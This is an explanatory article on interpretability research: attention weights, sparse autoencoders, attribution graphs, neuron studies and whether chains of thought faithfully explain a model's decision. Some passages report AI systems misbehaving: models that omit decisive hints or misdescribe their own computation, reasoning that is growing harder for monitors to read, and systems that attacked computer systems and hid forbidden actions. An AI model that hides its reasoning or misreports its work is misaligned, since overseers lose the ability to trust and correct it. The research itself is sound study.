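Suppose a two-layer model processes the words "never", "missed" and "payment". In the first layer, "missed" gives "never" a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, while "payment" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "payment" gives "missed" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2. After the adjustment, "missed" draws 0.3 from "never" and 0.7 from itself, and "payment" draws 0.4 from "missed" and 0.6 from itself. Rollout gives "never" a share of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in the final vector at "payment", "missed" 0.28 and "payment" 0.60. The second layer's weights alone would give "never" a share of zero.

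Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that decides whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and recorded how much the model's answer changed. The final layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, presumably because each position in that layer still represents its own word.

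The advantage was much smaller on a pretrained model, DistilBERT, that judged whether film reviews were positive. Rollout's correlation with another measure of importance was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that write text, rollout is biased towards the first words of the prompt, because every later position can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout on such a model with its own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. On questions about short passages, rollout's average precision was 23.1 and AtMan's was 73.7, although Abnar and Zuidema might have adapted rollout to such a model differently.

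Rollout still ignores the values, so it would favour the comma in the loan example. It also ignores which output the analyst wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, for image classifiers, rollout gives the same result whichever class the model favours. For the loan letter, it would highlight the same words as reasons for "refused" and for "approved". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout only to describe how attention would spread information under the method's assumptions, not as a record of how the model's vectors change.

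### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about attention concerned a network older and simpler than a large language model. It processes a text word by word in both directions, then uses a single attention layer to combine the results into one vector for classification. If attention weights explained predictions in any network, they would probably do so in this one.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is removed, and how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's representation. On film reviews, the weights had average Kendall correlations of about 0.3 and 0.37 with these measures. On messages about hockey and baseball, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. When they used a network that processes each word separately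 before attention, the correlation with the sensitivity measure rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that much of the mismatch arose because the original network mixed information between words before attention.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive both times. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either was misleading. There were exceptions, such as hospital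 records that indicated diabetes. Changing the weights did change those predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had found new weights separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. An average film review has 179 words, and the search had to preserve only one output number, so its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of weights can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

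"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) showed that some of the datasets in use were poor tests of whether attention weights explain predictions. On news articles, a network that weighted all words equally had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention, so the weights hardly mattered. On diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

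Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to copy the original network's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one network scored 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. Its attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original's, where the maximum is 0.69. A trained network can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, as Jain and Wallace had suspected.

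But the two sets of weights were not equally useful. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple model that processes each word separately, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the copying network's weights. The original weights were evidently larger for informative words. This supports the view that they are not arbitrary, but a word can help predict whether a review is positive even if this network did not rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that weights may serve as plausible explanations, but that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

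In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention weights by setting some to zero and rescaling the rest. According to Brunner and colleagues' summary, the output changed sooner when they removed weights in order of gradient (how strongly the output reacts to small changes) than in order of size.

Brunner and colleagues also proved a version of Jain and Wallace's point for transformers. If a text has more tokens than there are numbers in each of a head's value vectors, different weights can give the same head output. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so for a 300-token letter there are at least 235 independent ways to shift a head's weights without changing its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the model still computes only one set of weights. But a picture of those weights doesn't show which part of them has no influence on the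 output.

Some researchers still present attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences of a legal case that receive the most attention, cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument to defend this approach, and checks the result by removing those sentences. The evidence that the sentences mattered comes from removing them, which an analyst could do without looking at attention.

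### Explaining why a head attends where it does

More recent work treats attention as routing, in which the weights show where a head collects information but not what it collects or what the model does with it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages don't distinguish success from failure, though averaging over many heads could hide a difference in a few important ones.

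If attention is routing, one can ask why a head chose a particular route. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer this by splitting the vectors behind the query and the key into recognisable concepts, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", which a separately trained network identifies. (Researchers call these concepts features, but they are not named inputs like the columns of a loan form.) Because the score comes from multiplying a query by a key, it splits into a sum over pairs of concepts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this as

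$$s=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}z_i\,z_j\,s_{ij}+\text{bias terms}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ at the position collecting information, $z_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ at the position that may supply it, and $s_{ij}$ is how well the head's learned numbers match the two concepts.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". Its attention weights showed that it had attended to the first "Sally", but not why it chose that word over the others. The pairs of concepts showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" concept from the keys at "Sally" in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".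 They had to change so many heads probably because later heads make up for earlier ones that stop attending.

In another test, the model correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads that attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another that attended to it when the colour didn't. When they weakened the concept "yellow" and added "red" in these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No", although the prompt still said "yellow". Such an intervention gives much stronger evidence than a table of weights because it tests a prediction about what the model will do.

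The same approach can explain attention that makes no sense from the words alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head that, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having a laugh. The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the mismatch seems to explain only part of the original 0.87.

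A head's behaviour in one kind of text may also be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Luger and colleagues found that a head already known to track the width of lines also connects the two halves of split words and the two tokens that make up a year. It makes the year connection strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the weights nor the pairs of concepts had revealed this limit.

The number of possible concept pairs is a practical difficulty. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) works with 24,576 concepts at a time in the small model GPT-2. These make about 604 million pairs, so the paper examines only the most promising ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that fewer heads carry information between positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*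 (2026) finds matching concepts in queries and keys without training a separate network.

The pairs also explain a head's score for one position, but the weight on that position depends on the scores of all the other positions too. A head may attend to one kind of word when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first a higher score. Luger and colleagues have so far studied one pair of positions at a time, which cannot reveal such a rule.

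## How the computation is spread across neurons and layers

Some classifiers need no separate explanation method, because a person can follow the calculation. Suppose a lender's decision tree refuses an applicant after three checks: her debts exceed 40% of her annual income, a credit bureau has no earlier default on file, and her income of 52,000 dollars is below the required 55,000. Those checks are the whole calculation, so listing them is certain to be a faithful explanation, and anyone looking at the tree can see that another 3,000 dollars of income would have led to a different branch. This only works for small trees, and nobody can read a forest of 1,000 of them.

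Anyone who has a language model's parameters can likewise record every multiplication behind a refusal, but the record consists of billions of numbers without labels. Attention, which moves information between words, accounts for only part of them. After the attention step, each layer processes every position separately in a part called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is made up of neurons. A neuron takes the vector $x$ at one position and turns it into a single number, its activation. In many current models the formula is

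$$a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are lists of numbers learned in training. If $g\cdot x$ is 2 and $u\cdot x$ is −1.5, the activation is 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.64. If $g\cdot x$ is −4, the first factor is only −0.07 and the activation stays near zero, so this factor works as a gate. The neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the vector at that position (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Later layers receive the sum of everything that earlier neurons and attention heads have added.

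The fourth column of a loan form contains the interest rate because the form's designer put it there, but nobody decided what a particular neuron in the twentieth layer of a language model should represent, and training doesn't label it.

### Superposition

One way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Often these inputs seem to have nothing in common, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

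The leading explanation became superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations. A 2022 paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes its research on the insides of models, studied the idea in very small networks.

Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent five concepts in loan letters: divorce, debt, savings, car and brother. It can assign them, in that order, to directions in a plane spaced 72 degrees apart. The network detects a concept by measuring how far the current vector points in that concept's direction. If the letter mentions only a divorce, the reading is 1.00 for divorce, 0.31 for the neighbouring concepts debt and brother, and −0.81 for the other two. Ignoring readings below 0.35 leaves only divorce, which is correct. But if the letter mentions both a divorce and savings,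 the reading is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for debt, so the network detects only debt, which the letter never mentioned. Representing more concepts than neurons in this way, called superposition, therefore works only if most concepts rarely occur together.

The first neuron in this example activates at 1.00 for divorce and at 0.31 for both debt and brother, so it looks polysemantic. A network with thousands of neurons instead of two has room for far more directions that hardly interfere with each other. If networks work this way, studying neurons one at a time would never produce a clean list of concepts.

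### Learned features

Researchers who accept superposition try to find the directions first. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Each direction on the list is a learned feature. Training has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the vectors $x$ from one layer.
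2. Compute how strongly each learned feature is present, with negative results set to zero: $f=\max(0,\,W_e x+b_e)$.
3. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results to reconstruct the vector: $\hat x=W_d f+b_d$.
4. Adjust the numbers in $W_e$, $b_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many learned features at once. A larger $\lambda$ makes the description shorter but less accurate. For the network with two neurons, an autoencoder with five learned features could recover the five concepts, with $b_e$ serving the same purpose as the 0.35 threshold.

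A transcoder reproduces what a component does to a vector instead of the vector itself. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces all the attention and MLP parts of GPT-2 with transcoders. The ones that reproduce attention weights typically have 10 to 20 learned features active at each token, few enough for a person to look through.

The reconstruction is never exact. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million learned features on GPT-4. When they fed its reconstructions back into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Any explanation in terms of the learned features therefore leaves out whatever GPT-4 did with the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

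The list of features also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the learned features were shared. Two analysts could therefore use different sets of concepts to describe the same refusal.

### From Dallas to Austin

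A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. Attribution graphs are meant to show these links. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The paper examines whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

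They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features from a transcoder and fixed the attention weights at their values from the original run. They then added correction terms for everything the learned features failed to reproduce, so that the output was the same as before. With these parts fixed, the input to any learned feature $t$ is a simple sum:

$$\text{input}_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}+\text{corrections}+\text{constant}$$

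Here $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the link between $s$ and a later feature $t$. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 4 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 1 directly from "Dallas" and 2 from the corrections. The graph then explains 80% of that input, and the corrections are the unexplained 20%. The researchers removed the weak links and grouped learned features that seemed to mean the same thing.

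The graph for the Dallas prompt had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". A second path led from the word "capital" to a group of features that make the model name a capital. The graph also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model used both the two-step route and something like a memorised association. To test the two-step route, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" features from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

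Shapley values or LIME could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because "Texas" was not in the prompt. The experiment with California is also good evidence that the graph is faithful, since changing the proposed intermediate step in the original model changed the answer as predicted.

The researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying and chose which examples to present. Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graphs also don't explain why the heads attended where they did, which Kamath and colleagues later began to study.

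### The case for reading neurons directly

Training a second network to untangle the first makes sense only if the first is tangled. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that neural networks are mostly not tangled. Cammarata helped produce the classic evidence for tangling and works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of neural networks.

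Part of the essay reinterprets InceptionV1. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also now believes that the neuron for cats and cars simply detects a V shape that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

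Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts. Training these smaller versions directly tests the claim that a shortage of neurons causes them to combine unrelated concepts, although only in an image network.

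For language models the evidence is less settled. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these is called a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much clearer the neurons themselves have become.

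The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth into related meanings recursive generalization and regards it as orderly, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two or three jobs. Cammarata also says the figure changes with the threshold and advises against treating it as precise.

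### Testing the neurons of one model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, most neurons belong to separate groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

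An average can hide a large effect on a single token. Suppose the loss on a 100-token refusal is 1.0 per token, or 100 in total. A 2.9% rise adds 2.9, and if all of that fell on one token, that token would become 18 times less likely. It could be the token that decides between refusing and approving. The 2.9% is therefore better evidence about text in general than about any one decision.

The researchers also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does, and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Second, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Third, new text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than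 anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result comes from the least demanding test, because random text rarely resembles a neuron's preferred input. Even a vague description like "American places" might do well on it for a neuron that responds to Colorado, but the second and third tests are harder to pass with such a description. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant kind of function, but accept that some are truly polysemantic. The Colorado neuron, for example, occasionally has a separate function involving tornadoes.

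### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have the same effect on the model's output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activated the neuron did not mention "John".

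Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to see what neurons add. Anthropic introduced the J-lens in a July 2026 paper about a model's internal workspace. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one table per layer, which researchers can use to translate a vector from the middle of the model into tokens. For the Dallas prompt, such a tool should ideally show "Texas" in the middle layers.

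With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, for instance by switching between positive and negative activations, without counting towards the 1%. The result also depends on the accuracy of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to spoil the J-lens's average. Their improved version groups similar vectors, fits a separate table to each group and mostly discards groups that give poor results. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

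Shone and Dunlap also confirmed an older finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls facts through several paths at once. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of them. But an explanation that named only one neuron would be incomplete, and switching that neuron off might not change the answer.

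### Larger models use more neurons

The 92.2% came from one model, and the researchers left one expert untouched because it processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In Gemma 3, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rose anyway, because the largest model has 36 times as many:

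| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire had tested, inneratom-ai kept about 18% of the active neurons once it included the expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12%. Both figures are higher than the original 7.8% but still leave out most of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens before they reached the neurons. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering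 method grouped the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was also true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

At 286,000 neurons per token, a letter of 300 tokens involves about 86 million activations. Not all of them bear on the decision, since these are the neurons needed to predict all kinds of text almost as well as the full model does. About a hundred neurons are enough to control a narrower behavior, such as whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. A loan decision based on a whole letter probably needs a number of neurons between these two, but neither figure shows how many.

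*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to understand models mainly because of their unexpected behaviour, so results on familiar text have little value. The post suggests testing Goodfire's methods on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on nonsense, on system instructions and on prompts designed to make a model break its rules. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether people learn more from it about what the model will do than they would from reading the prompt.

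Other researchers doubted that the essay had changed much. In the *MIT Technology Review* article, as *Media Monitor* summarised it, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Potts's first criticism applies less to the November studies, which tested parts of the hypothesis. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90% if the two refer to different things, since it may be possible to describe most neurons individually while knowing very little about how they work together.

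### What an applicant could learn from the parts

Suppose a lender with a correct description of every neuron runs the model on the applicant's letter and finds that neurons for credit cards, divorce and unpaid balances were active before the model wrote "refuse". By the standard testingthewaters proposes, this explanation adds nothing, because the applicant already knows the letter mentioned all three. A useful explanation would show how the model got from these concepts to a refusal, and which of them, if different, would have led to an approval.

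An attribution graph could help most when the model infers something the letter doesn't mention. For example, a model might infer an applicant's ethnic group from their name and neighbourhood and become less willing to lend. Attribution scores could show that the name mattered, while a graph could show the ethnic group as an intermediate step, like Texas between Dallas and Austin. Wachter and colleagues could find dependence on race by changing a column in the data. A letter has no such column, but the lender could suppress the concept inside the model and see whether the decision changed.

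Sometimes one part of a model does explain a specific kind of mistake. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a model's wrong answers in certain multiple-choice questions to a single learned feature connected with harm. They tested this explanation by adjusting the feature, which raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. The explanation is short enough for a non-specialist to understand, but it covers a pattern across many questions, and an applicant usually wants to know about one letter.

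In practice, most refusals are still hard to explain with a graph. A graph normally explains one token, so the lender has to find the word on which the decision depended. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding a graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words. AI agents may now do much of that work, as they did for Goodfire's neuron descriptions, but someone still has to check the result. A lender that rents a commercial model usually can't see its activations. It can still change the income in the letter, run the model again several times and tell the applicant what happened. This answers the question the applicant is most likely to ask, and it requires no knowledge of neurons.

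### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

The research groups that did most to develop the full-decomposition approach have turned to narrower questions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. It had earlier reported that sparse autoencoders performed disappointingly on practical tasks.

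A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail. The team changed its priorities mostly because safety work has become more urgent. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. That often means learning what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation influenced the decision, and neither requires explaining the whole network.

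*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of splitting them into thousands of learned features. Sentences are much easier to read, but they can be plausible without being faithful, so they need the same testing as any other explanation.

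Individual neurons can be useful for these narrower tasks too. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. A lender could use the same approach to check for signs of a forbidden concept, such as ethnicity, without first explaining how the model reads the rest of the letter.

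Lindsey also worries that models increasingly solve problems without writing down how. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, people who rely on what a model writes will miss more of it.

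## The model's own account of its reasoning

A credit-scoring model returns only a number, so an analyst has to probe it to work out why it refused an applicant. When a language model makes the decision based on an applicant's letter, the applicant can write back and ask why. The model might reply, "We refused your application because your card balances are high compared with your income." The reply is fluent and specific, and the applicant can ask follow-up questions, but that doesn't make it a faithful account of how the model reached its decision.

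A model can write its reasons before or after its answer. If the model has already written "refuse", a reason it writes afterwards can't have helped produce that word, because each token depends only on the text before it. Reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the text from which it computes the answer, so it can influence the decision. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, usually in a separate block that users may not see.

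If $x$ is the letter, $c$ the chain of thought and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,c)$$

The last factor contains both the letter and the chain of thought, because the model still has access to the letter when it writes the answer. The chain of thought might include only income and debt while the applicant's name affects the answer directly. A reason written before the answer can therefore help cause the answer and still omit something decisive.

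Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret models. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Reasons given after the answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a reply like the lender's does not explain the model. When someone asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts text that suits the request. SHAP values come from measurements of the model, but in Sarkar's view this text has no such connection to the computation behind the first answer, because the model can't consult its own parameters or activations. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. Asking for the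 answer and the reason in the same prompt may improve the answer, but the reason is still only predicted text.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

*Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Singh and colleagues, is more hopeful about explanations in natural language. It argues that sentences can express patterns too complex for a list of scores, and that people can ask for more detail or ask why the model didn't choose another option. In interviews that the survey cites, doctors and policymakers strongly preferred explanations they could question in a conversation. For the loan letter, a sentence can state that never having missed a payment helped the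 applicant, which separate scores for "never" and "missed" cannot express.

The two positions are compatible, because language can express false reasons as well as true ones. The survey itself lists made-up explanations as a main challenge, and Sarkar thinks exoplanations are useful if products label them correctly. A loan officer could ask the model for arguments for and against a refusal and judge them on their merits, without assuming that any of them produced the decision.

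In Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, researchers compared a model's explanation with its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum, using learned features that Barez and colleagues describe as adding "something near 36 to something near 60". Another path found the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

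The explanation describes a correct way to add, but it misdescribes what the model did. One likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on sums rewards any internal method that gives the right total. Explanations of addition in the training text come from people, who carry the 1, so the model would learn to describe that method whether or not it uses it.

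### Whether a model can report its internal states

Sarkar's argument depends on the claim that information about the first computation is unavailable when the model writes its explanation. That claim is too strong for a transformer, because attention gives each new position access to vectors that the model computed at earlier positions, including the position where it chose "refuse". Those vectors contain intermediate results of the decision, so a model could in principle use them to describe how it decided.

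The design of a transformer limits a model's access to its own earlier computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that information can't move from a later layer to an earlier one except through the tokens the model writes. If a model with 80 layers works something out in layer 70 while choosing "refuse", only the ten layers above can use that result directly when the model writes its explanation. Ordinary training also does little to teach accurate reporting, because the people who rate the model's explanations can't compare them with the computation.

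Experiments are therefore needed to test whether models report accurately. In Plunkett and colleagues' study of apartment choices, the researchers had picked the models' preferences at random, so a model that only repeated what people usually want from an apartment would have got them wrong. The reports were partly right, so the models must have had some knowledge of their own preferences. But they could have got it without observing any internal state, for instance by predicting which of two imagined apartments they would choose.

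Other results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study which found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly, though a model could do this by judging how hard the question is, as an outsider would. Sarkar mentions a study in which models scored the importance of their own inputs about as well as LIME did, but this is a modest standard because LIME is unstable. When Mayne and colleagues tested models with small tables, the models usually failed to name the smallest change that would reverse their own answer, which is what an applicant wants to know when asking what they would have to change.

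### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding something to the prompt that they know will affect the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. A lender could do the same by adding a branch manager's note that reads "I would turn this one down".

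The best-known early experiment is in Turpin and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They placed solved examples before each question and reordered the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question, even when the answer there was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the possibility that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

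Anthropic used more obvious hints in 2025. One was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others put the answer in data attached to the question or in the code of a supposed grading program. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 0.8, added that 4/5 is 0.8, and gave 4 as the answer.

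Some of the unmentioned hints may have had no effect. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave 198 difficult science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a model reaches the right answer by guessing, one wouldn't expect its chain of thought to mention the hint. Anthropic's later work corrects for guesses spread evenly over the options, but a model that has already ruled out two of four options will guess right more often than this correction assumes.

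Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with openly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints that the models mentioned ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. Models mentioned hints that appealed to a person's opinion 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

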